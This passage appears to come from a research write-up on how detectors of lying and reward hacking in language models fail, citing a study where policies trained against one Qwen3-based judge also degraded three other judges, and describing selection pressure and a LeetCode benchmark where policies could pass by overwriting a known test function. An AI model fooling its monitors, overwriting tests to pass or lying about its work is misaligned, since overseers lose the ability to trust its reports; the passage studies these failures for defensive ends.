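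Even detectors built on different models can fail together. In three runs, Wong and colleagues trained policies against a judge based on the largest Qwen3 model, then applied three judges based on other developers' models to the same rollouts. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges used the same prompt and read the same text, and Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less accuracy.

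A detector also stops being fully held out if developers use it to choose between runs. If they keep whichever of ten policies detector B scores best, they favour policies that B overrates, even though B was never part of the reward. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of reinforcement learning, but it grows as developers discard more runs.

The safest checks use a different kind of evidence. In the LeetCode benchmark, the researchers ran each solution against the real tests and renamed the test function, so a policy could not pass by overwriting the function it knew from training. No such test exists for whether a model believes its own claims. Researchers can approximate one by training models to have known hidden goals and measuring how often two detectors miss the same lies in those models.
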